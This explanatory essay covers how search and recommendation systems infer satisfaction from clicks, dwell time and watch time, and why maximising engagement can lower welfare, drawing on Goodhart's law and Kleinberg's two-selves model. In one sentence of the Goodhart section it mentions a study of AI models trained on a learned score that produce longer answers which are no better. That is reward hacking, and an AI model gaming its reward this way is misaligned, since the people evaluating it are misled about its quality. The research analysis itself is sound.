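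In the Yahoo simulation, overestimating the low examination rates did little damage, and the corrected model still beat the uncorrected one. Underestimating them could do more harm, because it gives enormous weight to a few clicks far down the list.

The examination model fails under trust bias, which adds clicks to top results regardless of their relevance. If trust bias adds 0.1 to story A's click-through rate, the rate rises to 0.37, and dividing by 0.9 gives 0.41 instead of 0.3. Subtracting the extra clicks before dividing corrects this: (0.37 − 0.1)/0.9 = 0.3. This more general model has two numbers for each rank, one that multiplies relevance and one that is added to the product.

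Oosterhuis proved that methods of this kind can be unbiased only if the chance of a click at a given rank is a linear function of relevance. Real behaviour may not fit that condition. For example, if people notice an outstanding headline at rank 5 but overlook a middling one there, no single pair of numbers for rank 5 is right for both. Weighting also cannot help a result that the system never shows, because that result has no clicks to weight.

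Even if every examination rate is correct and the model fits, the corrected figure is the chance that a person who sees a result will click it. It measures appeal better than the raw click-through rate does, but people decide whether to click before they read the page.

### Wording and motive

People click on a headline or an abstract, so its wording affects the click separately from the page behind it. The eye-tracking study offers a little evidence of this. In the second phase, the judges also ranked the web pages that the abstracts led to. The preferences inferred from clicks agreed with the judges' ranking of the abstracts 83.1% of the time, and with their ranking of the pages 78.2% of the time. The difference was not statistically significant, but it is in the direction one would expect if some abstracts make their pages seem better than they are.

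Headline experiments isolate the effect of wording on clicks. Upworthy, an American site known for viral stories, routinely showed readers randomly assigned headlines for the same story and kept the version that did best. In *Negativity drives online news consumption* (2023), Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues analysed more than 22,000 of these experiments, covering about 105,000 versions of stories and 370 million impressions. Each extra negative word in a headline of average length raised the click-through rate by 2.3%, and positive words lowered it.

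The 2.3% increase is relative to an average click-through rate of about 1.5%, so one negative word added roughly four clicks per 10,000 impressions. The effect on one reader is small, but a ranking model trained on billions of impressions could easily learn it. Because the story behind the headline was the same, its value to readers can't explain the difference. The experiments don't show whether the extra readers were glad they had clicked. A negative word may mislead people, or it may tell them accurately that the story is serious.

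People also click to find out whether they are interested. In *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) surveyed users of CSDN, a large Chinese community for software developers. In the first survey, 94% of 5,556 valid respondents had at some time been unsure whether a recommended item interested them. Nine in ten agreed that opening a product page and doing nothing more implied they were not truly interested. In a second survey of 2,879 people, 59% said they felt frustrated or annoyed, or felt they had wasted their time, when they spent a while on a recommendation and then found it did not interest them. Developers may be unusually critical of software, and several of the yes-or-no questions were leading. Still, the surveys describe a common experience that a click log records as a success.

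Zou and colleagues then tested whether treating such clicks differently would help a video service with tens of millions of users, which had counted every click as a positive example. They picked out clicks after which the viewer watched a smaller share of the video than usual for that viewer, and labelled them as negative examples in one round of tests and as weak positives in another. Each test group had 80,000 users. Over seven days, next-day retention rose by as much as 0.67%.

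The gain suggests that a model loses useful information when it treats all clicks alike. It is weaker evidence about hesitation, because everyone watches some videos for less than their own average time, including some they enjoy. The relabelled clicks must have included some that viewers regretted, some where they were interrupted, and some on videos whose main point came early.

### Clicks against expert labels

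Inverse propensity weighting had a built-in advantage in the simulations that supported it, because they generated artificial clicks using the same rule that the correction assumed. When Hager and colleagues tested such corrections on Baidu's search logs, which record real users' clicks, they found no consistent gain against expert labels.

The score adds up the experts' grades for the first ten results, with more weight on the higher places. The table shows scores for a large language-based ranking model trained on Baidu clicks, with and without the correction, and for two much simpler methods. BM25, a formula from the 1990s, scores a document by how often it contains the query's words, giving rare words more weight.

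| Method | Score against expert labels |
|---|---|
| BM25 | 9.54 |
| Trained on clicks, no correction | 8.48 |
| Trained on clicks, inverse propensity weighting | 7.45 |
| Random order | 6.69 |

The uncorrected model in the table was the best of the models trained on clicks, but BM25 beat it. In smaller models, the corrections changed the score by at most 0.2 in either direction. Hager and colleagues trained a small model on clicks with the BM25 score as one of its inputs, and it ranked results worse than BM25 did alone.

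Four ways of estimating position bias gave similar estimates, and all found that users examined the top results much more than the rest, so a lack of position bias can't be the reason. The remaining possible explanations are the clicks, the corrections and the labels.

Baidu's log covers only the top ten results shown to users, while the experts also graded documents from much further down, among the first 1,000 candidates. A model trained on clicks therefore gets very few examples of bad results, and has little chance to learn that a page without the query's words is probably useless. BM25 scores pages almost entirely on how well their words match the query's. An experiment by Yu and colleagues on other search logs supports this explanation. When they added irrelevant documents to the training data as negative examples, models trained on clicks ranked the graded results better. Adding word-matching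 scores such as BM25 also helped those models, especially on rare queries. So BM25's lead probably reflects the lack of bad results in the log more than any error in what users clicked.

The gap in the log doesn't explain why a corrected model did no better than an uncorrected one trained on the same clicks. The examination model may be too simple for real users, although Hager and colleagues note that it helped in earlier simulations even when users behaved in more complicated ways. Yu and colleagues think a more likely cause is that a good search engine puts the most relevant results first. Rank and relevance are then correlated, so correcting for rank can also remove some of the information about relevance. Methods designed to separate the two helped only slightly on logs from the Chinese search engine Sogou. Over the top ten results, the best method scored 0.868 on a scale where 1 is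 the experts' ideal order, compared with 0.867 with no correction.

Expert labels are also imperfect. An expert judges a page using only the query, while the user knows why they typed it and may have already seen some of the results. Hager and colleagues suggest that experts and users may disagree about which pages are relevant. They could not check this directly because only 12.7% of the expert-graded queries appear in the click data they used for training.

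The Baidu results suggest most clearly that the corrections have little practical value, at least for a mature search engine judged by expert labels. They also show that a model learns little about recognising bad results from clicks on a good engine's top ten. They are much weaker evidence that users click on the wrong things.

### Language-model labels as a replacement

If clicks are poor at separating relevant pages from irrelevant ones, a language model might do that instead. In the comparison by Yu and colleagues, clicks beat a language model's labels only on common queries, but the sizes of the differences also matter when choosing between the two. The table shows agreement with expert grades over the top ten results on a set of Baidu searches, again on a scale where 1 is the experts' ideal order.

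| Trained on | All queries | Common | Middling | Rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 0.606 | 0.627 | 0.638 | 0.571 |
| Language-model labels | 0.631 | 0.620 | 0.654 | 0.621 |
| Both | 0.633 | 0.628 | 0.659 | 0.620 |

The model trained on clicks scores less than 0.01 higher than the other model on common queries and 0.05 lower on rare ones. On the Sogou data, its advantage on common queries was larger for the first result, which matters most. There it scored 0.92 and the other model scored 0.83.

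The two kinds of training also produced different weaknesses. Yu and colleagues added ten irrelevant documents, checked by hand, to the Sogou test. Both models' scores fell, but the score of the model trained on clicks fell much further. The language model's grades were too generous, with the lowest grade appearing far less often than in human experts' grades. It also tended to miss signs of a page's authority. The researchers gave it PageRank, a number that reflects how many other sites link to a site and how prominent those are, but this did not help.

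Combining clicks with language-model labels worked best overall, though on the Baidu data it scored only 0.002 higher than the labels alone. The combined model could weight the two sources differently for common and rare queries, but the weight it learned for the labels ranged only from about 0.97 to 0.99. The benefit seems to come from having both kinds of evidence, with little coming from choosing between them for each query.

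The comparison favours the language model in one respect, because Yu and colleagues gave it the same grading guidelines as the human experts who supplied the test grades. A model trained on its labels therefore learned the definition of relevance that the test used, while the users who clicked had never seen the guidelines. The result shows that language-model labels can replace much of what expert labels do. But clicks still had the advantage on common queries despite this, which suggests that language-model labels can't fully replace what users know about their own searches.

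### What Google uses

Google has enormous quantities of both clicks and human grades, and an antitrust case over its search business, *United States v. Google*, made some of its methods public. In his August 2024 ruling, Judge Amit Mehta described a ranking system called Navboost, which Google trained on 13 months of data about what users searched for and clicked. He treated this data as a major advantage over smaller rivals, which receive far fewer queries and so have little or no evidence about rare ones. In September 2025 he ordered Google to share some of its user data with qualified competitors.

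The same record shows that Google used human judgments as well as clicks. It paid raters to grade search results against written guidelines, and used the grades to measure the quality of its results and to train ranking models. One of those models, RankEmbed, learned from both search logs and raters' scores. Google's practice resembled the combined training that worked best for Yu and colleagues, but with people in place of the language model.

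Google's "information satisfaction" score is an outsider's estimate of relevance and quality, because raters grade results for queries that other people typed.

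## Are dwell time and watch time better measures of satisfaction?

The time a person spends on a page or video can sometimes show whether it disappointed them, which a click can't. A reader who taps a headline about Friday's train strike and leaves the story after three seconds was probably misled by the headline, while one who stays for two minutes probably found something worth reading. Companies added dwell time on pages and watch time on videos to their click data to separate these two cases, and both are almost as easy to log as clicks.

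### The 30-second rule

*Evaluating Implicit Measures to Improve Web Search* (Fox, Karnawat and colleagues, 2005) compared such signals with people's own judgments. People in a workplace used a modified browser that recorded what they did and asked them to rate the pages they visited and their whole search sessions. Their behaviour was associated with their satisfaction ratings. The best predictions for a single page combined three signals: whether the person clicked, how long they spent, and how they left the page or ended the search.

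Search engineers took a simpler rule from this study, counting a click as satisfied if the person stays for at least 30 seconds. *Modeling Dwell Time to Predict Click-level Satisfaction* (Kim, Hassan and colleagues, 2014) gives two examples where the rule fails. One person searched for "abdominal aortic aneurysm", spent 55 seconds on a difficult medical page and was rated dissatisfied. Another wanted a side dish for chicken parmesan and found one in 19 seconds.

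Kim and colleagues sampled 7,500 queries from the logs of a large commercial search engine to see how common such failures are. Assessors estimated how satisfied each searcher had been from the query, the searches before and after it, and the clicked page. They rated 82.8% of the clicks as satisfied. The researchers then discarded satisfied clicks at random until the satisfied and unsatisfied groups were the same size, so that guessing would be right half the time, and trained models to tell the groups apart.

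| Information the model used | Clicks classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Dwell time alone | 56.8% |
| Features of the query and page, without dwell time | 73.7% |
| Both | 74.2% |
| Features of the query and page, plus dwell time compared with typical times for similar clicks | 80.9% |

Dwell time alone was barely better than guessing at predicting satisfaction, and it added almost nothing to predictions based on the query and page. It seems to have helped more when the model compared it with the time that satisfied and dissatisfied people usually spend on that kind of page. However, some of the added features describe only those usual times, so not all of the improvement comes from dwell time on the actual visit. The assessors also worked from the query and page, which may favour models that use the same information.

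The typical times came from a second, larger set of clicks, in which Kim and colleagues counted a click as unsatisfying if the person then reworded the query. On easy pages, a click was more likely to be satisfying than not once the person had stayed on the page for about 160 seconds. The threshold was about 175 seconds on moderately difficult pages and more than 200 on difficult ones. It was about 210 seconds for people seeking technical help on computer companies' pages, and much shorter for shopping.

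The differences between these dwell-time thresholds are more useful than the thresholds themselves. Half the clicks in this set were unsatisfying, compared with about one in six in the assessors' original sample. When most clicks are satisfying, a much shorter dwell time is enough to make satisfaction more likely than dissatisfaction.

Dwell time also depends on how a company measures it. A search engine can record only when the person returns to click or search again, while a browser can record when they leave the page. *Comparing Client and Server Dwell Time Estimates for Click-Level Satisfaction Prediction* gives the example of a search for "Garfield" in which the dwell time was 145 seconds when measured by the search engine and 40 seconds when measured by the browser. Fox and colleagues used a browser, while Kim and colleagues used a search engine's logs, so their thresholds are not directly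 comparable.

### YouTube's change to watch time

YouTube's recommendations long favoured videos that attracted clicks. In *On YouTube's Recommendation System* (2021), Cristos Goodrow, YouTube's vice president of engineering, gives the example of someone looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match who clicks on a promising thumbnail and finds a person in a bedroom talking about the match. They try several more videos before they find the footage, and each failed attempt counts as a view. Goodrow writes that the company learned in 2011 that a click did not mean someone had watched the video, and began using watch time in 2012.

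YouTube changed how it suggested videos in March 2012 and began to change its search results that October. According to *YouTube Now: Why We Focus on Watch Time* (2012), the new system favoured videos that increased a person's total viewing time, including time spent on the videos they watched afterwards.

Goodrow writes that views fell by 20% immediately. A fall is what one would expect if people no longer had to open several videos to find the right one, although by the old metric the change was a failure. YouTube's 2012 announcement described the result as "less clicking, more watching" and reported that total viewing time rose immediately. Softpedia's *The site is emphasizing time spent watching as opposed to clicks* reported that total time on the site had fallen, although the average view had lengthened from 3.39 minutes in January to 3.95. That is a 17% rise, and offsetting a 20% fall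 in views would take a 25% rise. The two accounts may cover different periods, and YouTube did not say how large its increase was.

Even a large increase in viewing time would be weak evidence of satisfaction. YouTube had started ranking videos by their effect on viewing time, so more viewing showed that the new ranking worked as designed. In its announcement, YouTube also took more viewing as a sign that people were happier with what they found, and noted that more viewing created more opportunities for revenue. Goodrow later wrote that "not all watchtime is equal", giving the example of staying up late watching random videos instead of learning a language. YouTube has since added satisfaction surveys.

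### Satisfied without clicking

Longer visits are not always better, even when users don't regret the time. Users may stay on a page because they are confused or because they are interested, and they may leave quickly because the page was useless or because it answered their question in its first line.

Sometimes the search results answer the question. If someone types "train strike Friday" and the first snippet reads "Friday's strike is off", they can close the app without tapping anything. Researchers call this good abandonment. In a click log, it looks the same as a search that returned nothing worth opening, and dwell time can't distinguish the two because no page was opened. A follow-up search would suggest that the person was still looking, but the absence of one is weak evidence of satisfaction, since people who give up also stop searching.

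How far someone scrolls is just as ambiguous. *Bayesian Rational Search Engine User* (Ma, 2026) models a person who looks through a ranked list one result at a time. Each look has a fixed cost and reveals how good that result is, which also changes what the person expects from the rest of the page. They can stop at any point and take either the best result so far or an alternative outside the list, such as phoning the station. Their payoff is the value of what they take minus the total cost of looking.

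Suppose each look at a result subtracts 1 point and phoning the station is worth 3. One person finds a first result worth 9, takes it and ends with 8. Another finds a first result worth 0, concludes that the rest of the page is probably no better, and phones the station, ending with 2. The first person stops for what Ma calls a "commit" reason, while the second stops to avoid losing more points. A third person had decided to look only at the first result, whatever it was, because they trusted the ranking. The log shows the same depth for all three because each looked at one result.

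Under the model, a mediocre result also keeps people looking more reliably than an excellent or a terrible one, so a long scroll is no better a sign of satisfaction than a short one. According to Ma, a purchase or a completed booking can distinguish the cases, because it shows that the person chose something from the list. Ma also includes a long read among these signals, but a news app that relies on long reads still has to interpret dwell time.

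The model assumes that people weigh costs and benefits rationally and that looking at a result reveals everything about it. Scroll depth is ambiguous even without these assumptions, as long as some people stop because they are pleased and others because they are not. It can still help estimate relevance, since someone who keeps scrolling has probably not yet found what they wanted. Ma trained a ranking model on scroll depth in the Baidu logs, and its rankings agreed with expert labels better than those of comparable models trained on clicks.

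### Correcting for video length

Watch time is also hard to compare across videos, because a video's length limits how long anyone can watch it. Someone who watches for 20 seconds may have finished a 20-second clip or seen a tenth of a 200-second one. Ranking by raw watch time favours long videos, while ranking by completion rate, the share of a video that someone watched, tends to favour short ones because they are easier to finish.

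A third option is to compare how long a viewer watches a clip with a baseline, such as how long other people watched it.

| | 20-second clip | 200-second clip |
|---|---|---|
| Time watched | 18 seconds | 40 seconds |
| Completion rate | 90% | 20% |
| Share of the clip's viewers who watched no longer than this | 40% | 70% |

Completion rate ranks the short clip first. Raw watch time and the comparison with other viewers both rank the long clip first, but for different reasons. If only 30% of viewers had watched the long clip for 40 seconds or less, the comparison with other viewers would rank the short clip first, while raw watch time would still rank the long one first.

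Liu, Han and colleagues developed this approach at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, in *Relative Advantage Debiasing for Watch-Time Prediction in Short-Video Recommendation* (2025). They compared each viewing with other people's viewings of the same video, and separately with the same person's viewings of other videos of similar length. The second comparison accounts for people who watch everything for a long time.

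Comparing viewers of the same video can show which viewers a clip suits, but not whether one clip is better than another. The average viewer of every video scores 50% by construction, so a clip that delighted everyone gets the same average as one that bored everyone. This method removes differences between videos that Liu and colleagues treat as bias, though some of them may reflect quality. Comparing a person's viewing with their own habits keeps those differences, which is a good reason to use both comparisons.

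In a live A/B test, the version that combined the two comparisons raised watch time by 0.32%, the finish rate by 1.11% and the number of days people used the service by 0.03%. It lowered the skip rate by 0.86%. All four metrics measure behaviour rather than satisfaction.

### Counterfactual watch time

Normalising watch time for video length doesn't distinguish between people who finish a video. If two people watch a 30-second clip to the end, both have a watch time of 30 seconds and a completion rate of 100%, even if one has had enough and the other wants more. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Counteracting Duration Bias in Video Recommendation via Counterfactual Watch Time*, found signs of this in data from Kuaishou and WeChat, where people who finished videos liked or forwarded longer ones more often than shorter ones. This may be because finishing a long video takes more interest,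 but a long video also gives people more time to like or forward it.

Zhao and colleagues define counterfactual watch time as how long a person would watch if the video were long enough. The log records

observed time = the smaller of counterfactual watch time and video length

A viewer's counterfactual watch time is how long they would have watched if the video had not ended. It equals their recorded watch time if they leave early, but if they finish, we can infer from the log only that it was at least the length of the video.

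To connect this time with interest, they assume that a video's reward per second falls as a person watches, while the cost of each second stays the same. If the reward starts at ω and has fallen to ω/(w + 1) after w seconds, and each second costs c, a rational viewer stops when the two are equal:

w = ω/c − 1

A viewer whose initial reward is 31 times the cost stops after 30 seconds, and one whose initial reward is 61 times the cost stops after 60 seconds. If the clip is only 30 seconds long, both watch all of it and their watch times are the same.

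The training method treats people who finish a video much as the analysis of a medical trial treats patients who are still alive at the end. For an unfinished video, the loss grows as the predicted interest moves above or below the level implied by the watch time. For a finished video, the loss is large only when the predicted interest is too low to explain why the person reached the end. The model can therefore predict different levels of interest for two people who both finished, based on its other data about them.

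The method mostly did better than earlier corrections in offline tests, but the size of the gain varied. On the WeChat data, where people finished 45.5% of videos, Zhao and colleagues measured how often each method scored a viewing that showed interest above one that did not. Their method did so 70.3% of the time with one type of model, compared with 65.1% for the next best method, and 70.7% compared with 70.3% with another type. They also report that their method did better in a live A/B test.

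A more basic limitation of the offline test is that it also infers interest from watch time. Viewers counted as interested if they watched beyond a fixed time or finished a video shorter than that, so the results can't show whether longer viewing means more satisfaction. The theory assumes that it does, so someone who leaves a cooking video as soon as they learn the oven temperature counts as having little interest. The theory also assumes that people stop when watching is no longer worth their time, which is not true of compulsive viewing.

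### Estimating a hidden preference

*Mend the Measurement Gap* (Chang, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) combines watch time with other evidence in a model for YouTube Shorts, the site's short-video feed. The model treats watching, finishing, liking, disliking and survey answers as imperfect measurements of a preference that nobody can observe directly.

The model makes each prediction in two parts. A baseline uses only the video's length, the circumstances of the session and the viewer's general habits. A second part uses all the system's data on the viewer and the video to learn what the baseline doesn't explain. The model adds the two parts as log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p).

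Suppose the baseline gives a 15-second clip an 80% chance of being finished and a three-minute clip a 20% chance. If the full predictions are 90% and 36%, the second part has added about 0.81 to the log-odds in both cases. As far as finishing reveals preference, the viewer therefore likes the two clips equally, although they are far more likely to finish the short one.

The second part has three hidden numbers, which represent how much the person watches, how actively they respond, and whether the response is favourable. Only the first and third affect the ranking, because someone who tends to respond may leave a dislike as easily as a like. In tests, predicted watch time rose with a video's length, as it should, but the watching score used in the ranking stayed roughly flat. If people do get more from longer videos, this correction for length removes some of the real difference.

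The new model predicted watch time, likes and dislikes better than YouTube's existing model, but predicted completion slightly worse. Its completion predictions were better for videos longer than a minute and worse for shorter ones. Chang and colleagues take this as a sign that the new model captures genuine preference, because the old one could score well by predicting that people finish short videos. That is plausible, but less accurate predictions for short videos are not, on their own, evidence that the new model captures preference.

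In a 14-day A/B test, the new model raised YouTube's "primary viewer enjoyment metric" by 2.67%. Chang and colleagues do not define this metric, so it could be based on survey answers, behaviour or both. The new model also differed from the old one in several ways, so the gain could come from the correction for length, the use of dislikes and survey answers, or another part of the design.

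## How can rising engagement go with falling satisfaction?

Any system that ranks items by an imperfect proxy tends to overrate the items it puts at the top. A story may score highly because readers value it, or because of something unrelated, such as a public holiday that gave people more time to read. Because the system picks the stories with the highest scores, it selects for luck as well as value.

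### Selection error

In the simplest case, an item's score is its value to the reader plus random noise:

proxy = value + noise

Let the value and the noise be independent, with both following a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of zero and the same variance. If a story scores 4, its value and its noise add up to 4. Because both have the same distribution, there is no reason to expect more from one than from the other, so the story's expected value is 2, half its score. With normal noise of any size, the rule is

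expected value = proxy × variance of value ÷ (variance of value + variance of noise)

If the noise has three times the variance of the value, the expected value is a quarter of the score.

This error makes results disappointing but does not make them worse. Expected value still rises with the proxy, only more slowly, so a story that scores 6 is still a better bet than one that scores 4. The best ranking differs from the ranking by score only when some scores are noisier than others. A story that scores 3, with noise that has a quarter of the variance of its value, has an expected value of 2.4 and should rank above the story that scores 4. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of artificial agents, calls this the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, because Bayes' rule can correct for it.

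Noise does more damage when it is heavy-tailed, meaning huge errors are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. In a set of a million posts, for example, value and noise might both have a variance of 1. One post in every thousand might then get an extra 10 points for a reason unrelated to its value, such as a celebrity sharing it.

| Posts selected | Average value without the extra points | Average value with them |
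|---|---|---|
| Top 10% by score | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Top 0.1% by score | 2.4 | about 0 |

With the extra points, nearly all of the top 0.1% are posts that got those points by luck, and their average value is the same as that of a random post. Narrowing the selection from the top 10% to the top 0.1% raises the average score from 2.6 to 10 but lowers the average value from 1.2 to zero. Selecting more strictly on a proxy can therefore raise engagement and lower satisfaction, even if nobody cheats and readers stay the same.

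El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied how closely a proxy tracks its goal among the top-scoring items. With normal errors, the correlation falls to zero extremely slowly as selection tightens. With errors whose tail is heavier than the goal's, it can become negative. By their rough estimates, a proxy with an overall correlation of 0.99 stays useful under normal errors until one selects about one item in 50 billion, but under heavy-tailed errors, selecting fewer than the top 14% can be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1% safely with heavy-tailed errors requires a correlation of about 0.99995. A feed that shows a few dozen stories out of several thousand selects roughly the top 1%, and no behavioural signal tracks satisfaction anywhere near that closely.

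Those results assume that an item's error is unrelated to its value. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops this assumption. If value and error are both normally distributed and value varies more than error, harder selection keeps raising the expected value, whatever the relation between them. The paper also gives a heavy-tailed example in which the least valuable items tend to have the largest errors, so harder selection drives the value down to its minimum. A lighter tail makes the value fall faster in this example, so the effect of selection doesn't depend only on how heavy the tail is. Something similar could happen in a feed if the posts people most regret reading are also the ones they argue about most.

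### The four forms of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) lists selection error, which it calls the regressional form, as one of four ways a proxy can fail once someone optimises it. If a site picks the day's best stories by click-through rate over each story's first hundred impressions, some will make the list only by luck, and their rates will drop as more people see them.

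In the extremal form, optimisation pushes the proxy into a range where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. In an ordinary feed, readers may spend longer on stories they like. But a system that searches for the longest possible visits will find thirty-page slideshows and long arguments, where a long visit no longer means the reader liked the page. The engineers may have fitted too simple a relationship, such as a straight line through data from short visits when the true curve bends. Or the relationship itself may change beyond some point, as a wind gauge's reading stops tracking the wind above the highest speed it can measure.

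The causal form occurs when someone raises the proxy in a way that doesn't advance the goal. If readers tap through more pages of the stories they like, taps per story are a fair sign of interest, but splitting every story into twice as many pages raises taps without making the stories more interesting. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of AI models trained to maximise a learned score, gives the example of answer length. Longer answers may be better on average because informative answers tend to be long, but selecting for length can produce longer answers that are no better. Similarly, a feed that promotes long articles because they tend to be informative may fill up with long-winded ones.

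In the adversarial form, other people adapt to the metric to serve their own aims. For example, a publisher who learns that the app ranks stories by comments can end every story with a provocative question.

The forms often occur together. Satisfaction still rises under regressional error with normal noise, but the other forms can reduce it. None of them explains why someone would spend more time on a feed they value less.

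### A reader with two selves

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) offers an explanation that starts with a bowl of potato chips at a party. A guest eats nearly all of them, and the host refills the bowl. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have been hoping the host would move the bowl out of reach. A host who takes eating as proof of wanting can make a guest worse off while trying to please. In the paper's model, the platform likewise cares only about its users' welfare, so any harm to them must have a cause other than a desire to sell advertising.

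Each user in the model has a reflective self, who thinks ahead, and an impulsive self, who reacts to whatever is on the screen. Four numbers determine what happens:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it still wants more.
- W is the value of what the user could be doing elsewhere in the time one item takes.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
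- p is the chance that an item appeals to the impulsive self, in which case the user goes straight on to the next one without considering whether to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call this moreishness.

A session has two phases. During the first, the user's reflective self wants to be there. The user sees one item for certain, a second with probability q, a third with probability q², and so on, so the expected number of items is 1 + q + q² + … = 1/(1 − q). Each item gives a net benefit of v − W.

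The second phase begins when the reflective self has had enough. Further items are worth nothing to it, and each costs W in lost time, but the user can leave only when an item fails to appeal to the impulsive self. The chance of at least one extra item is p, and the chance of at least two is p², so the expected number is p + p² + …, or p/(1 − p). Adding the two phases gives

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

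utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In the model, utility stands for satisfaction and is the session's total net benefit as the reflective self judges it. The reflective self can also foresee how sessions tend to go, and it doesn't open the app if the expected utility is negative.

Take a reader for whom W = 1, v = 3 and q = 0.5, and let the app choose increasingly moreish stories.

| Moreishness (p) | Session length | Utility |
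|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (11 if the reader opened the app) | 0 (−5 if the reader opened the app) |

As p rises from 0 to 0.8, the session triples in length and the reader's benefit falls to zero. Beyond 0.8, the reader quits the app without first cutting down. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to going cold turkey, and note that people who announce they are deleting an account are often among the heaviest users. An app that maximises session length will settle at p = 0.8, where the reader gains nothing. Every measurement of session length will show an improvement until the reader quits.

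### Why session length can't reveal the difference

The same app could lengthen sessions by improving its stories so that they hold the reader's interest for longer. If this raises q from 0.5 to two-thirds while p stays at 0, the session grows from two items to three and utility rises from 4 to 6. Raising p to 0.5 also lengthens the session from two items to three, but lowers utility to 3. An A/B test that measures session length gives the same result for both changes.

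Session length can also stay the same when the stories improve, because its formula does not include v. If every story's value doubles from 3 to 6, with p at 0 and q at 0.5, utility rises from 4 to 10 but the session remains two items long.

A company can get a warning by tracking how many people open the app as well as how long they stay. People differ in what else they could be doing, and someone with a W of 2 gives up the app once p passes 0.5. If p rises from 0.5 to 0.8, this person leaves, while the reader in the table stays twice as long. The average session among remaining users gets longer, but fewer people open the app.

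An app can also insert a break into the feed. The break interrupts the impulsive self, so people who had already had enough tend to leave, while people who want more continue. Many departures at the break therefore suggest moreish content. Autoplay, by contrast, gives the reflective self fewer chances to stop watching. If autoplay increases viewing time much more for celebrity gossip than for science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish.

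The number of options on the screen also matters. If each thumbnail has a 20% chance of tempting the impulsive self, a screen with five has a 67% chance of doing so at least once. But more options also give the reflective self something better to pick. In an extended version of the model, Kleinberg and colleagues found that a platform maximising engagement tends to show more options than is best for the user. It can also show too few, because a user who fears getting drawn in becomes choosier about staying.

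### When engagement and utility rise together

Moreish items may also be better. A funny, well-told story can appeal to both selves. We can represent this by making the value of a story rise with its moreishness, so that v = 3 + 2p, with W still at 1 and q still at 0.5.

| Moreishness (p) | Value per item (v) | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 4.6 | 6 | 3.2 |
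| 0.883 | 4.77 | 9.5 | 0 |

Engagement and satisfaction rise together until p reaches 0.5, where the feed is best for the reader. Beyond that point, the extra unwanted items lower satisfaction more than the better stories raise it. Session length keeps rising until p is about 0.88, where the reader is again on the verge of quitting.

Kleinberg and colleagues proved that maximising engagement comes close to maximising utility if no available content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value per item. They also proved that whenever the two goals lead to different content, the most engaging content is more moreish than the most useful content, or it holds the reflective self's interest for longer but gives less value per item, or both.

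The second possibility does not require an impulsive self. Someone who wants to fix a tap may watch a five-part series (q = 0.8, v = 1.5) when a shorter, better one (q = 0.5, v = 3) is available. With p at 0 and W at 1, the long series gets five views and yields a utility of 2.5, while the short one gets two views and yields 4. The viewer is rational in both cases, but an engagement-based system will recommend the long series.

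### The cost of counting every choice equally

A click records that someone chose an item but not how much the choice was worth to them. This can lead a recommender to neglect people with unusual tastes, even if nobody ever clicks on impulse.

A hypothetical app has room for two stories. A football story is worth 1 point to anyone who taps it. A chess column is worth 10 points to the 5% of readers who love chess and nothing to the rest. With two football stories on the screen, every reader taps one on 90% of visits. With one football story and the chess column, chess fans tap the column on 99% of visits, and everyone else taps the football story on 85%. The app cannot identify the chess fans in advance. If it showed everyone the mixed screen, it would get taps on 85.7% of visits, compared with 90% for two football stories, so an app that maximises taps shows everyone two football stories.

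Under a different policy, the app explores first. It shows each reader the mixed screen for ten visits, then keeps the chess column only for readers who have been tapping it. The table compares the two policies over 100 visits.

| Policy | Taps per reader | Points per reader |
|---|---|---|
| Two football stories for everyone | 90 | 90 |
| Mixed screen for ten visits, then personalised | 89.98 | 134.5 |

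Exploration raises the total value by about half and loses roughly 3 taps in every 10,000. It loses so few because the screen has room for a safe choice beside the risky one, and because the app explores only at the start, while the benefit lasts for as long as the reader uses the app. But an A/B test that counts taps would give no reason to explore. The football policy therefore loses value because it optimises what the app can measure, and better predictions of taps would not fix this.

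This remedy works only if people's choices reveal what they value. If readers were tapping the chess column on impulse, the same exploration would identify the stories each reader finds most tempting.

### Using return visits to separate the selves

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a user either keeps coming back or quits. In *System-2 Recommenders*, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024) allow visits to become more or less frequent, and use their timing to infer what people value. The researchers reason that an enticing session may bring someone back soon but has no lasting effect, while a valuable session keeps bringing them back over a longer period.

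They represent visits with a Hawkes process, a statistical model in which each event temporarily raises the chance of another:

visit rate = base rate + Σ (a₁β₁e^(−β₁t) + a₂β₂e^(−β₂t))

The sum runs over the user's past sessions, and t is the time since each one. On average, a session triggers a₁ further visits through its moreishness and a₂ through its utility. The two effects decay at rates β₁ and β₂, and moreishness fades faster (β₁ > β₂).

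Agarwal and colleagues used rates of 4 and 1 in their simulations. If time is in days and a session triggers an average of 0.25 visits through each route, the session adds the following to the visit rate.

| Time since the session | Visits per day added by moreishness | Visits per day added by utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately after | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 12 hours | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| 1 day | 0.02 | 0.09 |
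| 2 days | 0.00 | 0.03 |

Both routes eventually lead to the same number of visits, but at different times. A system can compare how quickly someone returns after sessions with different content to estimate which content is moreish for that person and which is useful. It then ranks items by estimated utility alone. Likes and viewing time can help describe the items, but the system learns each user's preferences only from when they visit.

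Agarwal and colleagues proved that enough data will recover the two sets of preferences if the effects fade at different rates and some other conditions hold. One of these conditions is that a session's content does not depend on when the user visited before. Ordinary recommenders violate it because they use the record of earlier visits to choose content.

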